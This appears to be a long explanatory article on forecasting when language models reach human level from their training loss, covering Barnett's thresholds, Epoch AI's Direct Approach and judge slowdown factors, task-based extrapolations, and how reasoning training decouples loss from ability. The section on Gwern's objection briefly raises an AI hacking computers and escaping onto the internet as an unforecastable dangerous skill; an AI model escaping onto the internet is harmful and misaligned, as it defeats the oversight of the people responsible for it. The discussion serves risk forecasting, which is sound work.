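The 0.6 was also an uncertain estimate of entropy, and Barnett cites another of about 0.8. If the higher estimate is correct for one of his benchmarks, no predictor can achieve a loss of 0.6 on it, even though his line reaches that value. He tried several nearby thresholds and found that they changed the dates by a few years at most, but this shows only that the lines were steep, since a line can cross a threshold whether or not any predictor can achieve it.

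### The forecast dates and what happened

In March 2022, three months before Barnett's median date, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had a loss of 0.667 bits per byte on web pages. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a lowest loss of 0.638, for a model with 512 bytes of context. Neither figure is for one of the eight benchmarks, and a longer context would lower the second. But they suggest that losses on general text came close to 0.6 around the time the trend predicted and then fell much more slowly than a straight line would.

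The abilities Barnett expected of human-level models did not arrive on schedule. He thought such models would automate human labour, because most non-physical work can arguably be turned into a language task. No model could do most of that work in June 2022 or December 2024. He had allowed for some delay, since the first human-level models might be expensive and need expert users.

The forecast was too late if judged on text prediction. GPT-3 was already better than people at predicting text when Barnett wrote, and some much smaller models probably were too.

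In 2023, Barnett criticized his own method. In the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss reaches the entropy of the text only with infinitely many parameters and training tokens. If human level means a loss equal to the entropy, then, as Barnett put it, "it will take infinite compute to reach human-level performance". With the published exponents, each halving of the gap between the loss and the entropy takes about 90 times as much computing power, even with the best balance of parameters and data.

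Human-level writing doesn't require infinite computing power, so Barnett concluded that the threshold must be somewhat above the entropy. To find out how far above, he replaced the fixed loss with a test of whether a judge could tell a model's text from human text.

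## The Direct Approach: text that a judge cannot tell from human text

Barnett developed this threshold with Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach because it extrapolates the loss of language models directly. An influential earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra had instead used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need.

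The Direct Approach aims to find how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch thinks that automating science would probably have that effect, so its main example is a model that writes scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if experts could not tell these papers from real ones, the model would be at least as competent as the scientists. Barnett's reason, given in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), is that a judge could use any defect in the model's competence to identify its writing.

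### How much text an ideal judge needs

Suppose a judge knows the exact probability of each next token in human text, p, and under the model, q. The judge starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text. After reading each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a person by p/q.

Suppose again that people fill the cup with coffee half of the time, tea a quarter and water a quarter, while the model gives coffee 1/4, tea 1/2 and water 1/4. Each "coffee" doubles the odds that a person is writing, each "tea" halves them, and "water" leaves them unchanged. In bits, that is +1, −1 and 0. Human text therefore provides an average of

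0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25 bits

of evidence per cup. This is exactly the KL divergence, or reducible loss, of the model. A model with a small reducible loss gives the judge little evidence per token, so the judge has to read more.

The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence in either answer, which means odds of 9 to 1, or log 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and Abraham Wald worked out its theory in the 1940s. A judge who always stops at exactly 90% is right nine times out of ten, so the average evidence for the right answer at that point is

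0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats.

Wald showed that this average equals the evidence per token times the average number of tokens. So

average number of tokens = 1.76 / reducible loss in nats.

Halving the reducible loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs. Raising the required confidence to 99% multiplies it by about 2.6.

The formula is slightly off because judges rarely stop at exactly 90%. In the cup example, evidence arrives in whole bits and the judge needs 3.17, so they must wait for a lead of four. The formula predicts 10 cups, but the true average is 14. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) notes that the approximation would fail for a model that is almost always convincing but occasionally makes an obvious mistake, like an image generator that draws a hand badly. One such mistake can take the judge from doubt to near certainty.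 The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who wrote the review, did not expect the approximation error to matter much overall.

Real tokens also depend on the text before them, unlike separate cups. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by treating language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that a long enough sample reveals all of them. Under this assumption, the average evidence per token approaches the KL divergence as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that real language doesn't satisfy the assumption. Sempere found the approximation reasonable but wondered whether it holds for a text that reports a new scientific discovery.

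### Adjusting for slower human judges

People know neither p nor q. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal judge after each token, but by less:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log(p/q) / slowdown.

A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 gets only a fiftieth of the available evidence out of each token and needs 50 times as much text. Alternatively, the judge might notice one clue in 50 and miss the rest completely. A single wrong pixel could be strong evidence that a machine made a picture, for example, but nobody would see it. Both versions lead to the same average:

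average number of tokens for a human judge = slowdown × 1.76 / reducible loss.

Barnett and Besiroglu call this number the model's k-performance. They expect a chess program to play about as well as a grandmaster if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell it from another grandmaster and most games are shorter than that. Since 250 is an average, some judges would still identify the program within one game.

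### The computation needed to pass for human over 10,000 tokens

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted connects this to computation. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, its reducible loss is

406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.25 nats,

rounding at each step. An ideal judge would therefore need only about 7 tokens to reach 90% confidence, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 360, roughly a page of a novel.

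Now suppose that a model has to pass for human over 10,000 tokens with the slower judge. The ideal judge must then need 200 tokens, so the reducible loss must be 1.76/200 = 0.0088 nats, 28 times lower than Chinchilla's. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. For the best balance of parameters and tokens, the constants give

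reducible loss = 814 × (FLOP/6)^(−0.154).

Solving for 0.0088 nats gives roughly 10^33 FLOP, over two billion times Chinchilla's training compute. The model would have about 540 trillion parameters and need 4 × 10^17 tokens of training text, about 27,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

The relationship between computation and k-performance is a straight line only on a chart with logarithmic axes, though Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear. Producing text ten times as long that still passes as human takes about 3.3 million times as much computation. A small error in the slowdown factor therefore causes a much larger error in the estimated computation.

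The constants matter almost as much. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) lists the values from a later refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues: A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these, Chinchilla's reducible loss is only 0.14 nats, so an ideal judge needs 12 tokens and a judge 50 times slower needs about 610. The table shows the computation a model needs to pass for human over 10,000 tokens with each set of constants.

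| Slowdown factor | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 50 | 1 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 250 | 4 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^26 |

Rounding the exponents alone could change any of these numbers by a factor of two or three. The refit also left out five data points as outliers. Putting them back lowers the estimate in the middle row to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

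### The parameter ranges and the forecast dates

Epoch had no measurements of the slowdown factor, so it polled its staff. Their combined estimate has a median of 53, with a 15% chance that the factor is below 10 and a 15% chance that it is above 290. For the length of text, the staff used the length of a scientific paper as a guide and gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median of this range is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers at Epoch's average of about 5,600 tokens each.

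With the original constants, the two medians imply about 10^35 FLOP. If the two guesses are independent, the 80% range for computation runs from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP, without including uncertainty about the scaling law. Barnett criticized Cotra's estimate as "relatively uninformative" because it spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the range from his own guesses spans about 18. His personal estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, and he considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound.

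Epoch adjusted the distribution twice before forecasting a date. It lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, because developers had already trained a model at about that scale without producing transformative AI. It then turned the method's upper bound into a central estimate by moving every requirement closer to 10^25, multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7, so that 10^39 became 10^35. Epoch does not explain why it chose 5/7.

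The rest of the forecast depends on how quickly developers can increase computation. Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. It then projected growth in spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for the same performance. Under the default settings, transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, a 57% chance by 2030 and a 91% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2029. Epoch said these results were not its overall view of when transformative AI would arrive.

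Convergence Analysis, a group that researches scenarios for advanced AI, ran Epoch's interactive model with its default settings, got a median of 2033, and then changed the guessed inputs one at a time.

| Change to the model | Median date |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Text ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

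The ranges in the table cover the middle 80% of each distribution. Changes in the other direction had less effect because the model already included the assumption that a training run of 10^25 FLOP was not enough. The earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025.

The group had to use a separate version of the model, with somewhat different assumptions, to test the refitted constants. In that version, the refit moved the median date from 2054 to 2044 and the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Epoch's description of the model also gives A as 306 instead of 406, which may only be a misprint. If the model used 306, the requirement would be a little less than half the correct value.

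### What bad predictors make of the judge's task

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that people are much worse at predicting tokens than probably any GPT model, so a low loss could not indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett replied that this was a misconception several readers of his draft had shared. In his 2021 forecast, he had compared models with an estimated human loss, but the new method is based on whether people can tell a model's writing from human writing, and its formula does not include a person's own loss.

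He is right about the formula, but how well people predict text could still affect the slowdown factor. The judge is a person, and the ideal judge decides entirely by comparing probabilities.

Suppose a judge knows the model's exact probability for each token and compares it with their own estimate of how likely a person would be to write that token. On human text, the average evidence per token that a person wrote it is then the model's loss minus the judge's loss. If the judge's loss is one bit per token higher than the model's, roughly the gap in the Redwood experiment between people and a 125-million-parameter model, each token of human text gives them an average of one bit of evidence that a machine wrote it. After three or four tokens, they would typically be 90% sure that the human text was machine-written. They would label machine text correctly only because they would label all text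 as machine-written.

No slowdown factor describes this judge, because the evidence moves them in the wrong direction. Sempere similarly guessed that people sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other, either instead of updating too slowly or in addition to it. He also pointed out that judges who only updated too slowly could notice this and correct for it.

Real judges probably rely on other signs, such as contradictions, repetition and nonsense, which they can recognize without estimating probabilities well. A reader of the soup story would know a machine wrote it as soon as the boy compared soup to a daughter, so the slowdown factor for that model is fairly low. If a model's only faults were slightly wrong probabilities for "that's" and "that is", the ideal judge would still find evidence in every such choice, but a person would find almost none.

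Poor human prediction thus suggests a high slowdown factor for good models, whose remaining errors are mostly subtle. With a high factor, a model needs less computation to pass for human. Poor human prediction also suggests that the factor rises as models improve, but the forecast uses the same factor for Chinchilla and for a model with a reducible loss 28 times lower.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to find out. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a language model had written it. They would earn more for deciding quickly and for being right about 90% of the time, and they would practise until they were experienced. Dividing the number of tokens they needed by the number an ideal judge would need gives the slowdown factor. Repeating the experiment with different language models would test whether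 the factor is constant. When Epoch published its forecast, it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell model text from human text, and it called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in its forecasting model.

Even with this experiment, the forecast would depend on the scaling law. If volunteers needed 360 tokens to recognize Chinchilla, the slowdown factor would be about 50 with the original constants, under which an ideal judge needs 7 tokens, and about 30 with the refitted ones. The refit would then reduce the requirement for 10,000 tokens by a factor of about 20, rather than the several hundred in the table.

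Barnett also suggested a rougher way to estimate the factor. He proposed that anyone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not of a short blog post, should choose a factor between 10 and 50. One reader applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT and arrived at 25 to 75. This method relies on personal impressions instead of measurement. Coherent reasoning is also slightly different from what the judge tests, since a coherent text can still sound like a machine.

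### Producing human text and predicting it

Barnett had proposed a test with human judges in 2022, in his comments on the Redwood post. He argued there mainly with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, about what it means to be good at modelling language.

Barnett claimed that people were better than models at writing whole articles. He based this on the "true" distribution of internet articles, meaning all the articles that people have written or might have written. An article by a person is a typical draw from it, while a long article by a model of that time would probably be incoherent and have an extremely low probability under this distribution.

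He also considered two alternatives to human judges for measuring this, but rejected both. Comparing a new article with a collection of existing ones would give nearly every new article a score of zero, because new articles almost never match old ones word for word. Another language model could estimate the probabilities, but it might fail to detect the same lack of coherence and assign the model's article too high a probability.

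Rohin Shah objected that if the task is to produce whatever people produce, people are perfect at it by definition and no AI can be better. For instance, nobody can beat him at producing "articles written by Rohin", but this does not make him good at modelling the internet. Even a model that fools every judge might have an inhuman habit they all overlook, so its true score could still be close to zero.

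Shah also expected to fail the test himself, because a judge who could learn over time would notice the quirks of his style and his inability to imitate other writers on the internet. He thought a more reasonable question was when a model can beat people at fooling the judge, although a human judge would give people an advantage.

Barnett partly agreed. He wrote that a person asked for the probabilities of whole texts would probably have a very high loss, because they would not think of many kinds of text that exist. But he argued that models also give almost no probability to nearly all real texts, and that one could choose a narrower distribution, such as books. Shah still held that the models' advantage on single tokens also holds for whole texts.

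Shah's own proposal was to have a person continue a text and count how often the continuation matches the real one. Long continuations almost never match, so in practice one would shorten them, eventually to a single token. Predicting a single token is essentially the task in the Redwood experiments.

Barnett and Shah were mostly talking about different directions of the KL divergence. The loss measures D(human‖model), which is high when people write things that the predictor gave a low probability. The other direction, D(model‖human), is high when the model writes things that people would not. A person in the model's place can do badly on the first and well on the second.

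This distinction also reveals a gap in the Direct Approach. The number of tokens a judge needs to recognize a model's text depends on D(model‖human), but the scaling law gives only D(human‖model). The two are nearly equal if all of the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, though they can differ enormously if the model sometimes writes things a person never would.

A model that is perfect except for putting 1% of its probability on nonsense at every position has a reducible loss of only 0.01 nats. The formula predicts that an ideal judge needs about 175 tokens to tell its text from human text, and that a judge 50 times slower needs nearly 9,000, the length of a whole scientific paper. But the model writes its first nonsense word after 100 tokens on average, so any careful reader would usually notice on the first page.

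### Whether the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present their estimate of computation as an upper bound, because a model can be as competent as a person without writing like one, and because there may be ways to automate science that take less computation than imitating scientists. Epoch calls the bound "soft". Sempere, who liked the approach and recommended publishing it, described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The main condition is that the scaling law continues to hold. He noted that the law's formula has four adjustable constants plus E, and he expected most of the uncertainty to come from this condition.

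The nonsense example shows one way the bound could be too low, and the slowdown factor creates another. Barnett's argument that any defect would give the model away is strictly true only for an ideal judge. A human judge who needs 50 times as much text misses most of the evidence, possibly including signs of incompetence such as an invalid step in a proof. A model could then pass the test without being able to do the scientist's job.

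A stricter judge would fix this, and Barnett and Besiroglu do allow the judge special tools and unlimited time. But better judges have lower slowdown factors, which greatly raises the compute estimate. With an ideal judge and the original constants, passing for human over 10,000 tokens takes about 10^44 FLOP, 10,000 times Barnett's hard upper bound. The most sensible judge for a forecast would notice every scientific error and ignore harmless differences in phrasing, but no single number describes that judge.

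Other commenters doubted that a model that could pass as the author of a paper could also do science. One wrote that most research requires observing the world, and that a model trained only on text might never learn some of the necessary patterns. Barnett agreed and said that his aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, which might not be enough to transform science. Another commenter pointed out that a paper's length is a poor guide to the amount of thinking behind it. An equation that describes nature can be very short, but finding it requires keeping many things in mind.

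A similar difficulty is that the constants come from models trained on internet text, and a scaling law for scientific papers could look different. A commenter added that AI companies had probably already trained on all the papers they could get, so their models' average loss could keep falling as they add other kinds of text, without any improvement in science. Barnett had no scaling data for scientific text and said he would like to include some.

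He thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, although he considered the existing alternatives even worse. He thought its main advantage was that it could be tested. One could use it to predict how much computation a program needs to play tic-tac-toe, chess or Go as well as people do, and compare the predictions with what developers actually needed, but the 2023 report does not do this.

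Epoch revised the forecast several times in 2023 and early 2024. In March 2024 it switched off the interactive version because of changes to its website, but left the code available. *AI scaling*, which describes Epoch's research as of November 2026, still lists scaling laws among its subjects, but this does not show whether Epoch used the Direct Approach in its own forecasts in 2025 and 2026.

One weakness Barnett listed in 2023 was that a model's loss may not reveal much about its abilities, in which case forecasters would need its scores on practical tests instead. The commenter who had raised the problem of human prediction also recommended using such tests, first to measure how well people do and then to estimate the loss at which models match them.

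## Tying loss to measured performance on tasks

A forecaster can also test models and people on the same tasks and find the loss at which the models match people. The forecaster gives a test, such as a set of exam questions, to several models with known losses. A curve fitted to their scores and losses then shows the loss at which a model would reach the human score, and a scaling law converts that loss into an amount of computation. People don't have to predict tokens for this method, so how badly they do it doesn't affect the estimate.

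Suppose that the scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^((loss − 1.90)/0.05)).

A model with a loss of 1.95 nats scores 27%, one with 1.90 scores 50%, and one with 1.85 scores 73%. The human-level loss is 1.83 nats if people score 80% and 1.79 if they score 90%. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, reaching the lower loss takes about nine times as much computation, so estimating the computation needed requires an accurate human score.

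The average human score on a benchmark is often a poor measure of human ability. A language-processing researcher who commented on an early forecast of task performance from loss pointed out that people lose many points on ambiguous questions, which they read differently from the people who wrote the answer key. A model can therefore match the human score without being as reliable as a person who has a reason to get the answer right.

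### Finnveden's and Owen's extrapolations

Lukas Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* applied this method to GPT-3 and seven smaller models from the same OpenAI paper. He used 11 categories of tests, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He scaled the scores in each category so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant his estimate of the best possible score, which he put about 5% above the human score where one was available.

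He plotted the results against loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently many for the small models and made them unusually good for their size. His crucial assumption was that two models that predict text equally well also do about equally well on tasks, even if one is small and was trained on a lot of text while the other is large and was trained on little.

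Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat at first and then rose steeply. On ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models, even the full-sized GPT-3 was only starting to beat guessing. GPT-3 was already doing very well at completing passages, so the loss at which a model would match humans on ANLI, if there is one, had to be much lower than the loss at which it would match them on completion.

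Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more computation, and that an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. His best guess was that a scaled-up model that beat the tests would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. He noted that the tests provided little evidence about a model's ability to plan over the long term or come up with new scientific ideas.

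In 2023 he added GPT-4, which had results on only four of his benchmarks. Its average performance was on trend, but the model beat the forecast on school science questions and fell short on two other tests.

David Owen tested the method more systematically in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 36 model sizes, estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, and fitted curves to the weaker models' results to see how well the curves predicted those of the stronger models. The average error for overall scores was 6 percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in computation. More than half of the predictions for individual tasks had an error below 10%, but some were far off.

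Owen extrapolated that models would pass the human score of 80% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26. Using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, the losses at those two amounts of computation are about 1.81 and 1.78 nats. The eightfold increase in computation therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.03 nats.

Such a loss also has little meaning apart from the scaling law it comes from. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the lowest possible loss at 1.82 nats, so under it no model could reach 1.81. For the same 6 × 10^25 FLOP, it gives about 1.88 nats.

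### How the human-level loss varies by task

An overall score averages over tasks that behave very differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a simple trend of the form

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b,

and found a close fit for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend at all.

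The method fails differently for each of these. If scores rise and then fall, the curve can cross the human score twice. If there is no trend, there is no human-level loss to find. If scores jump suddenly, there is a human-level loss, but it can't be worked out from the scores of models from before the jump. Some tasks outside the 39% therefore still have a human-level loss, though it may be impossible to predict.

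Even the shape of the curve can depend on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used several of the same tasks and training texts. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one study but not in the other, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other study covered a wider range and did show a trend, so some of the irregular tasks may look more regular with more data.

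Results from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, illustrate how far apart the human levels can be. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same text, cleaned to remove the test questions. With an ordinary training method, the losses were 1.826 and 1.606 nats. The values in the last column of the table come from extending a straight line through the two scores to 80%, the human score Owen used for BIG-Bench.

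| Test | Score at 1.826 nats | Score at 1.606 nats | Loss at which the line reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 18% | 44% | 1.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19% | 43% | 1.27 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 32% | 48% | 1.15 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 30% | 37% | 0.24 |

Two points are far too few for a forecast, real curves aren't straight lines, and people would not score exactly 80% on all four tests. But a single loss threshold would have to represent both 1.30 and 0.24. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so there is no line to extend.

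### Gwern's objection

Gwern criticized loss-based forecasting in a 2021 discussion on LessWrong, after someone had argued from GPT-3's score on the Penn Treebank that the model was only a year or two ahead of the trend. He asked at what loss a language model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. Nobody could answer that, and nobody could have predicted the loss at which models would start to learn new tasks from a few examples, as GPT-3 had. He wrote that a score of 0.80 bits per character doesn't show why it is useful "where 0.90 is largely useless".

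He suspected that the loss curve looks smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of sudden improvements. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills one after another, and each lowers its average loss by 0.001 nats. The loss falls smoothly by 1 nat in total, even though the model learns each skill suddenly. When the loss has fallen by 0.5 nats, someone who sees only the curve can tell that the model has learned about half of the skills, but not whether hacking is one of them.

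In the same discussion, another participant replied that researchers do study how loss relates to particular abilities. The participant cited a Google chatbot whose ratings for sensible and specific answers improved almost linearly as its perplexity fell, and admitted that arithmetic might be an exception but expected exceptions to be hard to find. The count by Lourie and colleagues doesn't support that expectation, although many of their irregular tasks show noisy results rather than sudden changes.

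*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that every task has its own curve relating performance to loss, and that a model's loss determines how well it does on each task. The curves differ greatly between tasks and don't always slope the same way. But models trained on the same text to the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size, amount of training or even architecture. Once one model has acquired a skill at a certain loss, developers can expect others trained on the same text to acquire it at about the same loss.

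This works for skills that some model already has. Gwern was asking about skills that no model had yet, which have no curve to consult. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from Owen's tests, which showed that prediction "requires some pre-existing progress". If every model so far has failed every hacking test, the scores are all zero, and we can't tell from them whether models would succeed at a slightly lower loss or only at a much lower one. If a skill is dangerous, a warning that comes only after models begin to succeed may come too late.

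### Models with equal losses and different abilities

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives some support to Finnveden's assumption that equal losses mean equal abilities. It compared models' losses on their training text with their losses on other text and on tests. The relationship between these losses depended mainly on the training data. Model size, context length and the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) made little or no difference.

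Chen and colleagues found a large exception by changing the optimizer. Training text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. An ordinary optimizer lowers the average loss over all of them, and may settle on parameters far from the best ones for any single source. Their method, Nexus, favours changes that help several sources at once, so the final parameters should be closer to the best ones for each source, and perhaps also for tasks that don't exactly match any of the sources.

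With 3 billion parameters, the ordinary model had a loss of 1.606 and the Nexus model 1.602. The Nexus model was more accurate on GSM8k (59% versus 44%) and on a harder mathematics test (40% versus 32%). Its average over eight tests was also higher (40.3% versus 37.1%), although its GPQA score was 3 points lower.

The difference of 0.004 nats is too small to explain this. Another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats and raised the average by 2.3 points. At that rate, 0.004 nats would raise the average by 0.3 points, not 3.2. A stronger setting of Nexus gave a model with a worse loss (1.622) but a slightly better average (37.7%) than the ordinary one.

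The mathematics and programming scores are all whole percentages, so those tests may have had only about 100 questions each. But on GSM8k, the Nexus model solved over 95% of the problems that the ordinary model could solve, plus additional ones that account for the gain. That pattern is unlikely to result from which questions happened to be chosen. For the 1-billion-parameter models, whose losses were identical to three decimal places, the average gain was smaller, at 1.7 points.

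The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. On GSM8k, the Nexus model's loss was only 0.032 nats lower than the ordinary model's, but its accuracy was 15 points higher. *LLMs on the Line* plots losses against losses, where the Nexus model would hardly stand out. The difference still matters to a forecaster, because repeating the straight-line calculation with the two Nexus models moves the GSM8k threshold from 1.30 nats to 1.48.

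Other training choices have similar effects. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. After the same further training on reasoning problems, lower-loss models usually did better, but in three of the five groups some did worse than higher-loss models. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) found that a loss 0.017 nats lower brought no overall benefit on seven tests. This is weaker evidence because the models had only 130 million parameters, and models that small score close to chance on several of the tests.

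*Neural Thickets* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A trained model has many nearby parameter settings that are better at particular tasks, and the average loss doesn't reveal them. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how close their parameters are to settings that are good at mathematics.

Some researchers have stopped using average loss for this reason. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to predict a model's task scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. This keeps information that averaging discards, but it doesn't give a single loss value that could be called human level.

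### How the text and the tokenizer move the threshold

Measuring loss on different text can move the threshold further than using a better model would. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model from Chen and colleagues had a loss of 1.606 nats on one text collection and 1.302 on another. This 0.30-nat difference is larger than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, about 0.25 nats under the original scaling law.

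Subtracting a constant would not fully correct for this, because the loss at which models reach a given task score can depend on their training data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short description. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve, so one threshold would have worked for both. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss, so each group would have needed its own threshold.

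On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the choice of text even reversed which training collection looked better. The models and their answers were the same, and only the horizontal axis of the graph had changed.

The threshold also depends on the tokenizer. A threshold of 1.81 nats per token at 4.5 characters per token is equivalent to 1.61 nats per token at 4 characters per token. A threshold of "1.8 nats" is therefore incomplete without the text, the tokenizer and the training data of the models used to derive it. Developers change all three between generations of models.

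### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

A model's performance on a task can also change while its parameters, and therefore its loss, stay the same. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from examples written by a stronger model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 48.4% when it answered immediately and 68.9% when it could first write out its reasoning. A graph of score against loss would show both scores at the same loss.

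The same experiments compared the reasoning model with Qwen2.5-14B, the base model it was built from. The text came from mathematics competitions, and the team tested only positions where the next token was hard to predict. The base model's best guess was right 41.9% of the time in the easiest of three overlapping groups and 20.7% in the hardest. The reasoning model got 41.6% and 20.4%, so learning to reason had hardly changed its ability to predict the next token.

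These figures are for top-1 accuracy, so they don't rule out a change in loss. A cleaner test would measure the loss of one base model on the same text before and after it learns to reason.

Dong and colleagues then had the model reason before predicting each token. At first, it predicted only 3.3% of tokens correctly in the easiest group. They trained it with reinforcement learning, having it try several lines of reasoning and rewarding each one that ended in a correct prediction. This raised its accuracy to 45.1% in the easiest group and 23.8% in the hardest, about 3.5 points better than predicting without reasoning. Its score on MMLU-Pro rose only from 68.9% to 71.1%.

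As a control, the team gave the same starting model ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics text. Its score on a separate set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, while the model that had learned to reason about tokens reached 56.3%. More training on the task that loss measures had made the control much worse at reasoning. Ordinary training rewards a model for imitating finished text, which rarely contains the long trial and error of a reasoning model, so the control may have become less likely to work through problems.

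Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used a reward based on probability instead of correct guesses:

reward = log(probability of the true token after reasoning) − log(its probability without reasoning).

If reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 20% to 50%, the reward is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats. The average reward over real text equals the amount by which reasoning reduces the loss. A model that can reason before each token therefore has two losses, one with reasoning and one without.

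The team trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on the same text, one with this reward and the other with ordinary next-token prediction. The table shows each model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests, before and after the base model and both copies went through the same further training on reasoning problems.

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
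|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| More ordinary next-token prediction | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Rewarded reasoning about tokens | 36.0% | 42.5% |

More training on ordinary next-token prediction barely changed the model's overall average. Its mathematics average rose from 24% to 31%, but its science average fell from 35% to 32%. Training with the reasoning reward raised both. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when they gave the ordinary method 35 times as much data to equalize the computation.

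If a forecast uses a curve based on models that answer immediately, it fairly clearly sets the human-level loss too low for models that reason first. It therefore overestimates how much pretraining the task requires, and the error grows as developers get better at teaching models to reason.

### Measures that forecasters use instead of loss

Many recent forecasts extrapolate test results directly, without using loss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed a common measure called the task time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. Capability indices, such as Epoch AI's, combine scores on many tests into a single number.

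Time horizons and indices both reflect improvements from reasoning and reinforcement learning that the pretraining loss may not capture. A time horizon is also expressed in the time humans take to complete tasks, whereas marking a human level on an index requires human scores on the same tests. Both measures depend on which tasks the researchers choose.

Loss is also harder to obtain for some commercial models than it was for GPT-3. When Finnveden updated his graphs in 2023, he estimated the loss of Google's PaLM 2 from a leaked report of its size and training data, and placed GPT-4 on them using an outside estimate of its training compute. Researchers who train their own models, such as Chen and colleagues, still report losses, and anyone can measure the loss of a model whose parameters are public.
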